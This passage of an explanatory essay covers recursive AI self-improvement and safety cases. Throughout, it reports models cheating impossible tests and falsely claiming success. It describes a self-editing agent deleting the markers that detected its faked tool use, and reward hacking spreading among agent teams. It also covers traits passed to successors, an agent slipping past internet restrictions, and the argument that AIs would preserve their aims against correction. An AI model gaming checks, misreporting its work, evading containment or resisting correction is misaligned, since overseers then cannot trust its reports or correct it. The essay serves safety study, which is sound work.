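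In practice, the supply of chips for experiments grows because companies keep buying more. Better software may also let the same chips run more experiments, which restores some of the lost feedback. But Greenblatt's formula assumes that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. If some experiments need a large training run, better planning cannot replace it, and the shortage limits progress more than the formula implies.

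Training runs also take time, however many chips a company owns. Brinsa says that an experiment which now takes an afternoon to set up can still wait for a training run, and that ten quick experiments can yield nothing worth keeping. Small experiments are faster, but their results do not always hold at full size, as Anthropic found when its agents' research on supervising stronger models did not carry over cleanly. But the researcher who told METR about skipped experiments had been short of labour, not chips. Experiments that need little compute, and that nobody had time to try, may still yield a good deal of progress.

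METR looked for limits in algorithms, data, and computing power for both training and experiments, and saw no evidence of any that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. Its view of these limits changed several times as it learned more, and it is not confident in the conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so O'Shei's objection and METR's answer remain largely untested in public.

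Research judgement is a different kind of limit because people can supply it for as long as they stay involved, but their speed then limits the whole process. If people still have to do a tenth of the work and cannot do it any faster, the process can never go more than ten times as fast, no matter how good AI becomes at the rest. Epoch AI's test and the rejected research projects suggest that models still lack much of this judgement. As AI speeds up everything else, the human share takes up more of the total time, which gives companies a growing incentive to remove people from the process, and a company that keeps them may have competitors willing to do without them. This is one way weak recursion could become strong recursion without anyone intending it.

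Tasks whose results are hard to check may hold AI back for longer. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can grade the answer, and METR limits its finding of a doubling to well-specified tasks for a similar reason. AECI mostly contains easily verified tasks, so it may overstate how much models have improved at everything else. Kinniment and colleagues do find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. But when an AI oversells a weak result, as both models did in Epoch AI's test, someone has to do extra work to check it, or the mistake carries over into the next round of research.

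If AI first speeds up the work that is easy to check, that could slow a runaway process but also make it more dangerous. Much of what a company most needs to know about a new model, such as whether it will behave well in untested situations, is hard to score. Models would then become more capable faster than people can learn whether to trust them. Rodriguez makes the related point that when models arrive sooner, people have less time to verify that each one is safe before it starts helping to build the next.

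## Whether a system's aims survive its own retraining

A company with less time to check each model will miss more flaws. A flaw in ordinary software stays in the product until someone fixes it, but a model that helps to build the next one may also pass its flaws on. Anthropic has warned that rare misalignment in today's models could compound as those models build their successors. Behind the warning is an argument with five premises:

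1. Developers know the present model's aims only imperfectly.
2. The model shapes the data, the grading or the design of its successor.
3. Errors in its aims or its work pass to the successor.
4. People cannot find and correct those errors before the successor starts work on the next model.
5. Each successor is more capable, so the same error does more harm.

If all five hold, a company could start with a model that behaves well and, many generations later, have a far more capable one that works towards something nobody chose. An "aim" here can be any stable tendency to bring about certain results or take certain shortcuts, even if it is nothing like a human wish.

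The second of the five premises is the least open to dispute. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code and does some of the grading. A model that picks the training examples can alter its successor even if people alone set the objectives.

### What developers can know about a model's aims

Developers cannot test a powerful model by putting it where it could do serious damage, so alignment researchers rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the network and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how far the results apply to the model in real use. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider this judgement one of the hardest parts of the work. All four authors work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body.

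They also cite discouraging figures that the companies published in 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default when given a coding task that was impossible to complete honestly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples.

However, the companies found and counted this behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. If developers could continue to detect misalignment this well, little harm would follow from the first premise.

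But further training can make the knowledge out of date. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that after training on harmless reasoning problems, models could reason their way around their safeguards without any trick from the user. The training had made them more compliant in general, and in their reasoning they played down how harmful a request was. Conitzer counts this among several recent failures that he is not sure anyone clearly anticipated. A little safety training aimed at reasoning was an effective remedy, but a developer has to discover the problem before applying it.

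### How a trait passes from one model to the next

The most striking evidence for the third premise comes from an effect called subliminal learning. Alex Cloud and colleagues first described it in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. The basic experiment goes like this:

1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, through an instruction or through training.
2. The teacher produces something unrelated, such as thousands of lists of numbers.
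3. A filter throws out everything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. Researchers train a "student", which is a fresh copy of the original model, on the remaining lists and ask it to name its favourite animal.

The student tends to name the teacher's animal more often than a control student trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers. Cloud and colleagues also transmitted misaligned tendencies, and used code and written reasoning as well as numbers.

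*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, September 2026) confirmed the effect but found it very uneven. With the Chinese model Qwen, students of a teacher that loved Donald Trump mentioned him in about 78 per cent of answers about politicians, compared with about 0.06 per cent for control students. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma and almost absent in the French model Ministral. For three animals it was reversed. A filter would have had little evidence to use, since a simple classifier scored 0.53 at telling a teacher's number lists from ordinary ones, where guessing scores 0.5.

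*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) extended the experiment to eight new training tasks and found the effect in all of them, though its strength again varied widely. In text summarisation, a preference for whales transferred almost every time, while a preference for giraffes never did.

The main challenge to these results is that they may depend on the training method. Most of the experiments on open models use LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect first strengthened and then weakened as the add-on grew, and that it vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of answers when the test opened with the same standard instruction as the training data,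 and in 13 per cent when it had no such instruction. The rate before training was 9 per cent.

This greatly narrows the route by which a frontier model could pass on hidden traits, because pretraining adjusts all of a model's weights and a successor is often a different model from its predecessor. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains that a trait corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity, and that part of this direction is specific to the model, so the signal is weaker for a different one. But Cloud and colleagues also got the effect reliably from OpenAI's models through the company's own training service, whose methods are not public. A successor can also pick up traits that aren't hidden, such as learning to cut corners from examples in which its predecessor did so.

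Almost all of this work covers a single step from teacher to student. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested ten steps. They trained three copies of Qwen to prefer owls, then trained each new generation on filtered numbers produced by the previous one, always starting from a fresh copy of the original model. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6 per cent in the next generation and 21.1 per cent in the tenth, so after the first step each generation kept, on average, about 90 per cent of the previous one's rate.

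The trait had also become harder to see in the models' answers. When Vo and colleagues removed Qwen's standard opening instruction, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but a probe of their internal activity still found the trait on every test question. A tester who left out that instruction and judged only by the models' answers would have missed the trait.

There were only three chains, and two were chosen because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter. Still, the inherited trait faded instead of compounding, which counts against the simplest version of the third premise. But that trait was a love of owls, which does not raise a student's score, so training does not reward it. Each new round of training can bring back reward hacking, because it does raise the score.

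### When self-improvement wears safety away

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that edits its own code. The agent keeps an archive of all its working versions. In each round it picks one, reads that version's test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own harness. The language model inside, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stays the same. After 80 rounds, the agent solved 50 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench, a standard programming test, up from 20 per cent at the start.

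The researchers then gave the system a different goal. Claude sometimes pretended to use its tools and made up passing test results. To detect this, the researchers had the harness record each real tool use with special markers. If those markers appeared in Claude's ordinary text, Claude was faking the tool use. Agents could score up to 2 points for fixing the fault.

One line of agents reached a score of 1.67 without gaming the check. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes by removing the markers the check relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The pretence continued, but the check could no longer detect it. The researchers had already hidden the checking code from the agents because gaming was more common when the agents could see it.

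The system tends to choose high-scoring agents as parents of the next versions, so if no one had read the code, it would have been more likely to build on the cheating agent than on the honest one. A person could read this change only because it was in the harness and not in the weights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, but the cheating figures for Claude Opus 4.7 suggest that the underlying problem persists.

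Systems can also become less safe when nothing in the test rewards it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They found it whether agents improved their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the order in which they do things). The table shows the share of harmful coding requests that the agent carried out in two of these cases.

| What the agent improved | Before | After | After an attempted repair |
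|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of its past strategies | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

In the first case, the agent had only stored lessons from ordinary programming tasks. In the second, it had learned to write three answers and combine them. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which was often the most dangerous one when the request was harmful. The repair in both cases was an added instruction, such as to treat memories as references rather than rules.

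Models that trained on their own data became less safe gradually, but a customer-service agent with a memory declined suddenly. It behaved steadily for about fifty rounds, then issued an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. It soon adopted refunds as a way to please, and its safety had collapsed by round 60.

Researchers have since studied what successors inherit. Pu and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system that can edit its own method of improvement as well as its harness. The experimenters planted test tasks that used websites with unverified security certificates. To pass, the system added a standing instruction to skip checking a site's identity. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tests. The habit probably persisted because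 it didn't lower the system's scores on those tests.

### Why catching an error may not stop it

The fourth premise is that people will not correct errors in time. One objection is that they often do, as Zhang and colleagues did. AI reviewers can also check far more work than people can. But a November 2026 study suggests that good detection may not be enough.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that a correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade any attempt to get around the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

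Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions. In the first round, with the record still empty, 33 per cent cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

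Next, Vaid added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, where agents could learn a method that worked, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them there cheated anyway. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat reduced copying only from 96 to 68 per cent.

The timing of the warning mattered a great deal. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test before anyone had accepted the cheat, 20 per cent went on to cheat, compared with 82 per cent when the same warning came afterwards. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they received no warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two.

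The cheating spread between agents rather than through retraining, because no agent's weights changed. The habit also did not last well. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39 per cent. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on one problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds, but no agent cheated on the next problem. Vaid leaves open what would happen if accepted cheats were included in a training set.

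Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Better training may therefore remove the problem, but the ranking of models may depend on the setting. Vaid notes that another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. For a company with tens of thousands of agents working on its next model, the practical lesson is to keep bad work out of shared records and to test agents in groups as well as alone.

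### What an inherited error would cost

The fifth premise is the least tested, because it concerns systems that do not exist yet. Conitzer describes three levels that AI self-improvement might reach if it takes off. At the first level, AI is much better at hacking and proving theorems but stays within the digital world. At the second, it acts directly in the physical world, for example by running robot factories, and people can still follow its reasoning. At the third, people no longer understand what it is doing and can give it almost no useful guidance.

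An error at the first level could do serious damage, but people would understand it and could start repairing it. At the third level, they might not recognise the error at all. Conitzer doubts that anyone knows which level to expect. Anthropic seems to expect something milder, at least at first. In a passage Conitzer quotes, the company argues that faster research will not by itself speed up elections or reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

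Capability on its own is a poor guide to how safely a model will behave. More capable models may make fewer errors, and Claude Opus 5.5 behaved better in Vaid's tests than most of the weaker models. But when Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models memories of past successes, the very capable Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most likely to act against its users' interests, and GPT-5 was the least likely. Expected harm could also rise even if errors fell steadily. If each generation made half as many errors as the last, but each error did three times the damage, expected harm would grow by half each generation.

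### The arithmetic of accumulated error

Suppose each generation keeps the aims of the one before with a probability of 0.99, whatever happened earlier, and that aims once lost never return. The probability that the original aims last for *n* generations is then 0.99^*n*, which is about 60 per cent for fifty generations. If the probability per generation were 0.95, the result would be about 8 per cent, and if it were 0.999, about 95 per cent.

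The model assumes that the generations are independent, which is doubtful, since they share data and methods. Dropping that assumption makes the outlook slightly better. Suppose half of all chains never fail and the other half keep their aims with a probability of 0.98 at each generation. The average at the first step is still 0.99, but 68 per cent of chains last for fifty generations. The model also assumes that nobody ever corrects a failure, and this assumption matters more.

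A second model allows for correction. Let *E* be the error that has built up, *e* the new error that each round adds, and *c* the fraction of the existing error that people or tools remove in a round. The error after the next round is:

*E′ = (1 − c)E + e*

The total error *E* stops changing when each round removes as much as it adds. If each round adds *e* and removes a fraction *c* of the total, this happens when *cE = e*, or *E = e/c*. For example, if each round adds one unit and removes a fifth of the total, the error rises to five units and stays there. If each round removes only a twentieth, the error settles at 20 units. With no correction, it keeps growing by one unit per round and reaches 50 units after fifty rounds.

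The experiments give a rough idea of *c*. In Shao and colleagues' two cases, repair undid about 38 per cent of the damage from memory and about 20 per cent of the damage from workflow. If every round of repair did as well, error would settle at roughly three to five times what one round adds. In Vo and colleagues' chains, the trait weakened by about 10 per cent per generation without any repair. None of these experiments measured repeated correction in a frontier model, but they show that the first model, which has no correction, is too pessimistic as a general description.

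The second model can easily be too optimistic. One reason is that *e* may grow as models become more capable. If each generation introduces 10 per cent more error than the last, the total eventually grows by 10 per cent a generation too, however large a share people remove.

A single *c* also treats all errors as equally easy to find. Suppose each round adds one unit of error, a tenth of which no available test can detect, and people remove half of the detectable error each round. The detectable error settles at 1.8 units, while the undetectable error reaches 5 units after fifty rounds and keeps growing. By then, every test would show a stable and fairly safe system, even though the tests would miss most of its error.

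The pessimistic conclusion therefore depends mainly on one version of the fourth premise, that people cannot find the errors that matter most. If *c* stays well above zero for every serious kind of error and *e* does not grow, imperfect inheritance is a manageable engineering problem. Even then, one serious error at the wrong moment could be too many, because the model describes the level at which errors settle, not the worst that can happen before they do.

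Some kinds of drift, such as model collapse, have known remedies. In model collapse, models that train only on earlier models' output gradually lose rare words and unusual cases. The engineering87 blog's *When AI Builds Itself: Recursive Self-Improvement and the Problem of Drift* (2026) illustrates this with a program that draws 60 samples from a bell curve, fits a new curve to them, and repeats the process with the new curve. Each fit loses on average one sixtieth of the variance, a measure of spread, so only about half is left after 40 generations. Adding real data in each generation slows the loss, though a share of about 10 per cent does not fully prevent it.

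*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a modified training method that reduced the transfer of hidden traits while students still learned most of the intended task. Rewording the teacher's data, which seems a more natural precaution, often failed. The same blog post describes SAHOO, a 2026 design that measures how far each new version has moved from its specification and keeps the old version if the distance is too great. The designers found that useful gains came mostly in the first few cycles, and that after about five to eight cycles further gains came with greater losses in alignment. Such a limit works only for drift that the measure can detect.

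### Whether an agent can trust what it builds

So far people have done the checking. In full RSI the model would have to decide for itself whether its successor was sound, and a less capable system cannot work out in advance everything that a more capable one will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an idealised version of this problem in 2013, in a paper on what they called tiling agents. These are agents that build successors of the same kind, which build further successors in turn. As the engineering87 post explains, the difficulty comes from mathematical logic:

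1. A parent agent approves a child only if it can prove that the child will act safely.
2. The child acts only when it has proved, by the same rules of logic, that its action is safe.
3. The parent cannot go through all the child's future proofs in advance, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever those rules prove safe really is safe.
4. Löb's theorem rules this guarantee out. A sufficiently powerful set of rules can prove "if these rules prove P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P.

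If the parent had the guarantee for every statement, its rules could prove every statement, including false ones, and its proofs would be worthless. The parent can safely vouch for a child that uses weaker rules, but then each generation can prove less than the last. With simple attempts to avoid the problem, the agent either refuses to approve an obviously safe change or puts off an important action forever, because it can always prove that a later version will do it. Researchers have since found technical workarounds for parts of the problem, but no complete solution.

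Löb's theorem applies to agents that require proof, which today's models do not. Zhang and colleagues named their system after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but replaced its proof requirement with test results, since it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI will help. This avoids the theorem but brings back the weaknesses of testing, including agents that remove the markers. The theorem therefore has little direct relevance to neural networks, but it shows that even a perfect reasoner could not check once and then trust every later generation.

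There is also a well-known argument that the problem should largely solve itself. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep it, because a successor with different goals would do less to achieve it. A capable model would therefore work to ensure that its aims survived retraining, and would probably get better at this over time.

The argument is sound about motive, but a system with a motive to preserve its aims may not be able to do so. A neural network's aims are spread across billions of weights, and nobody yet knows how to copy them exactly into a different network. A system might preserve a simplified version and lose the parts that are hardest to express, which could include its safety constraints. The argument applies equally to bad aims, so a system with slightly wrong aims would have the same reason to protect them and to resist the people trying to correct it. A drive to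 preserve goals therefore helps only if the aims were right before the drive took hold. In the second model above, the drive would lower both *e* and *c*. If it halved both, the error would settle at the same level as before.

### Handing alignment research to AI

A leading proposal for aligning systems more capable than humans is to use AI to find errors if people cannot find them fast enough. Bowkis and colleagues describe a typical version. Developers start with an agent that they have good reason to think is not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The agent helps them study the next agent and estimate the probability that it is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the next agent joins the work, and people gradually hand over more of the research.

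The case for using AI agents to align their successors is quite strong. AI is already speeding up the research that makes models more capable, and safety research that relied on human labour alone would fall further behind. If each agent is only a little more capable than the last, its predecessor may still be able to align it. Anthropic's agents have already outperformed human researchers on one alignment problem, at least at small scale.

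Conitzer welcomes some AI help with alignment research but thinks that fully automating it is close to a contradiction in terms, because building the AI that does the research would itself be the last piece of alignment work people ever did. From then on, the combined system would either be aligned with humanity or not, and nothing people did would change it. He doubts that people can get this last piece right when they have no clear idea of what they are preparing for.

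Conitzer allows one possible exception. If the AI could simulate human beings with perfect accuracy, it could in effect go on consulting them. Nobody can do this at present. An imperfect simulation would depend on a learned model of what people are like, and that model is one of the things the original alignment work would have had to get right. Conitzer thinks relying on an automated process for safety would be a "Hail Mary", though better than nothing if recursive self-improvement is going to happen anyway.

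His objection is strongest against a complete and permanent handover. The plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe is gradual, and people have not made their last contribution as long as they can still reject an agent's work. Supporters can also argue that the last contribution need not be perfect, because a roughly aligned AI might recognise and fix its remaining faults when people no longer could. This depends on whether those faults have affected its judgement of what counts as a fault.

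Bowkis and colleagues find a problem that arises even during a gradual handover in which no agent is scheming. Some research tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment, are crisp, meaning that experts can agree on whether the answer is correct. Others are fuzzy, and people's judgements of some fuzzy tasks consistently err in one direction. Capabilities research consists largely of crisp tasks, since researchers can use a benchmark score to check whether a change worked. Alignment research depends much more on fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what an honesty test implies about a model's behaviour in real use.

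An agent that learns from human approval will also learn the mistakes in human judgement. Its remaining errors will tend to be those that reviewers miss, because training has removed the ones they catch. This is a reason to think *c* could approach zero for the errors that matter most. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as saving a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test could see the name. Agents produce far more research than people can read carefully, and later work may rest on arguments that people cannot follow.

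Even if every study is right, people can combine the results incorrectly. Suppose each of ten studies has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly clearing a scheming model. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten will clear it is about six in a million. But copies of the same agent may have produced all ten, using the same assumption about how models work. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that this assumption is false, and that a false assumption would lead every study to clear the model. The chance that all ten are wrong is then at least 10 per cent, so together they provide little more evidence than one study would.

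Human science has the same faults. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an invisible medium that carried light, until experiment and theory forced them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues reply that physicists could be wrong for decades without disaster, whereas an alignment researcher who wrongly declares a powerful model safe may not get a second try. If the new agent will itself do alignment research, assessors must estimate not only whether it is scheming but also whether people will be able to judge its work well enough to assess the agent after it. The tiling agents faced much the same requirement in logical form.

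Most of this is argument rather than experiment. The comparison with human research can also favor using AI, because the alternative to flawed AI research on alignment may be very little research in the time available. But the evidence so far fits the concern, since both models in Epoch AI's test overstated their results even though the researchers could measure the true gain.

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for work that people cannot reliably grade. The first is to train them on related tasks with known answers, such as predicting the results of alignment experiments, and rely on the skill carrying over. Nobody can confirm that it has without a way to grade the harder task. The second is to break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can make more reliably, for example by having two agents debate a claim until they reach a single point that a person can decide.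 Some of those smaller judgements will still be fuzzy, and there is no good existing method for combining answers whose errors are related.

Researchers can test both approaches now on problems with known answers. Agents could try to reproduce finished research that is too recent to be in their training data, or non-experts could use AI help to judge work that experts have already assessed. In another proposed test, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team uses other agents to help find them. The share of errors the second team finds would be a direct estimate of *c* for errors designed to escape notice.

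## What could show that such a system is safe

Even a good estimate of how many hidden errors people catch would not settle whether a company should deploy a particular model. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that fully autonomous RSI should wait "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. That condition has little force until someone works out what would satisfy it.

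### What "safe to deploy" means

No engineer can show that a machine is safe in general. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adopts a more modest standard from older safety-critical industries, that a system be acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines "safe enough" as posing no unacceptable risk, and "deployment" as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. By this definition, a company that uses a model to train the next one is deploying it, even if it never releases the model to customers.

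"Safe to deploy" is a claim about a particular system, a stated use, a level of risk and a period. For example, a company might claim that one version of a model can write training code for its successor in an isolated computing environment for the next three months, with less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious harm. Self-improvement makes every part of such a claim harder to support.

A good test result for one model is weak evidence about even a minor update to it. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks of GPT-6 Astra, but cancelled the release because the new version did worse on alignment tests. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that it was less honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. The tests were useful here, but thorough assessments take much longer than the few weeks planned between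 these versions. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, is putting a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, during which the company may well produce several new models.

The stated use matters because tests cover only the situations that testers think of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks. When staff began to use it on a limited basis, it failed in ways that none of the existing tests had captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and restored limited access. Research on a successor is a similarly long and open-ended task.

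The level of risk is hard to establish by testing alone, even with a perfectly cooperative model. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. Passing 3,000 tests without a failure therefore rules out only failure rates above roughly one in a thousand, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, if the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's busiest platform did one task each, about 30 would fail.

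That calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. A model that recognises a test may behave well only until the test ends. Tests can also saturate, meaning that every new model scores near the top and the results no longer distinguish between them. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, notes that METR's measurements of long tasks are becoming less reliable because tasks that take people several days are hard to assemble.

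A safety claim limited to a period such as three months could miss harm from a flaw that passes to a successor, because that harm may occur after the company has retired the original model. The claim would have to cover whatever the model leaves behind. The assessor may also be an AI. OpenAI already uses automated investigators to follow up warnings from its monitors, and it expects models to do most of its security work soon, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If an AI assesses the new model, the safety claim about that model also depends on a claim about the assessor.

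### Capability thresholds

Companies have mostly tried to manage these risks with capability thresholds. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains that a company using them promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay development or deployment if those safeguards are not ready. For instance, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that consumers could not easily get that help. People can accept this promise without agreeing on how soon the danger will arrive. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 company policies, most of which use such thresholds.

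OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds: High, for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for models that could open unprecedented new ones. Models at either level need adequate safeguards before deployment, and Critical models also need them during development, whatever OpenAI plans to do with them afterwards. The framework tracks AI self-improvement alongside biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. Rules that apply during development are particularly important for self-improvement, because a model can contribute to its successor long before release.

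Safety thresholds can change what a company does. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. It extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, which it estimates adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work covered. Many Astra training and testing jobs stopped until engineers could move them to more secure environments, and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while the company gathered more evidence of alignment. But OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Much of the document dated from 2023. A company may learn enough in three years to write better rules, but it is also most tempted to loosen them when they start to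 restrict its work.

Self-improvement has no natural test like those for hacking, where a model either breaks into a system or doesn't. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) criticised companies for setting numerical thresholds without rigorous justification, and pointed out that several models together might cause a disaster that tests of one would not reveal. Measurement error adds to the problem. Anthropic's early-warning threshold is a doubling in the pace of progress, and METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, on both sides of that threshold.

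### What researchers and a working group made of the problem

Many researchers in this field doubt that anyone could set useful "red lines", meaning limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from frontier companies, universities and other organisations, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the interviewees disagreed about red lines.

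They mainly objected that a precise line would be a poor guide to the danger. A company can easily check whether a model has reached a certain benchmark score, but the model might reach it harmlessly, or become dangerous without reaching it. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the worry much better, but nobody knows how to measure it. One interviewee, at a frontier company, expected verification to be "a nightmare". Another observed that even a compiler optimisation, a routine change to the software that translates code into a form computers can run, could count as self-improvement.

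Red lines were also hard to time, because a limit that takes effect too early may block useful work, and one that takes effect too late is useless. A former frontier-company researcher called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". That trustworthiness is the best argument for them, because nobody can negotiate an exception to a crude, public rule.

The interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, partly on the recommendation of earlier participants, and used Claude to sort the transcripts into positions for their charts. The interviews also predate most of the events of 2026. Field notes that models have since passed some of the milestones that interviewees had named as warning signs, such as top human performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One interviewee had predicted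 that any fixed threshold would look "pretty silly" in hindsight, and the passing of these milestones partly supports that prediction. But the thresholds may equally look silly because nobody had decided what to do when models reached them.

Almost all the interviewees supported more transparency, and five volunteered that they preferred it to fixed thresholds. They suggested mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their research and more visibility into internal deployment. These measures would help people notice a problem in time, but someone would still have to decide which findings should stop the work.

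The leader of Conitzer's working group at the FAR.AI event wanted a list of specific, achievable conditions for considering such a system safe. One person refused to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list. The others were sceptical too, but over two sessions they filled a spreadsheet with conditions, assuming that several would have to hold at once. The proposals ranged from the concrete, such as fixing cyber vulnerabilities first, to the abstract, such as a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI with the good of humanity. Between these was a guarantee, which Conitzer doesn't believe was a joke, that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

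The group proposed many conditions but did not agree on a test. Conitzer thinks this was because members were imagining different outcomes, from a better version of today's AI to something beyond human understanding. Better cybersecurity would be a sensible condition for the first but nearly irrelevant to the second. Attendees at a safety event are probably warier than most AI researchers, but that doesn't explain their disagreement. Conitzer finds the modest conditions unsatisfying and would first want a coherent way to think about the question.

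### A safety case, step by step

A threshold determines when a company must add safeguards, but someone still has to judge whether those safeguards are good enough. In aviation and nuclear power, operators write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes structured safety documents as a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It accepts that they can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour nobody designed.

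The guidelines list what a case should contain. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from a Chinese technology news site, give further details. A case for a single training run could go like this:

1. The claim is that continuing this run, in these environments and with these monitors, poses no unacceptable risk before the next review.
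2. The claim rests on several sub-claims. Training does not teach the model to misbehave. If the model misbehaves anyway, it cannot escape its sandbox, the sealed-off environment where it works. If it tries to, monitors will notice and the run will stop in time. After an incident, staff can find out what happened and undo the effects.
3. Each sub-claim needs evidence. For training, staff and AI agents remove tasks that a model could cheat on, and graders penalise attempts to cheat. For containment, partly trained versions of the model attack the sandbox so that engineers can close the gaps. For monitoring, an urgent alert pauses the run automatically if nobody responds in time. For recovery, the company keeps records of the agents' actions that nobody can alter, and traces every place where a misaligned model generated data or graded answers.
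4. Reviewers then look for rebuttals, or reasons why a sub-claim might be false despite the evidence. For example, a model might behave well because it recognises a test. OpenAI's answer is to track how often this happens and set a level that blocks further progress. A model might also learn to hide its intentions if graders score its written reasoning, so the guidelines keep that reasoning from automated graders.

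If reviewers find a rebuttal that the company cannot answer, the company has to add safeguards, narrow the claim or stop. OpenAI had to deal with a real one that same month. An agent had got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. By November, OpenAI had concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that frontier training should have no live internet access. Teams of its strongest models now continually try to break out of the new environments. Repairs like these make a case stronger, but any case that relied on the old restrictions would have been wrong.

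The September guidelines cover training runs but not deployment. The November document adds a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it reaches the public. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitors because it cannot yet fully trust a model's alignment. As a model gains access to more systems, safety depends more on its alignment. Building a successor requires broad access to code, data and computing power, so the case for letting a model do it would depend heavily on alignment, for which the evidence is weakest.

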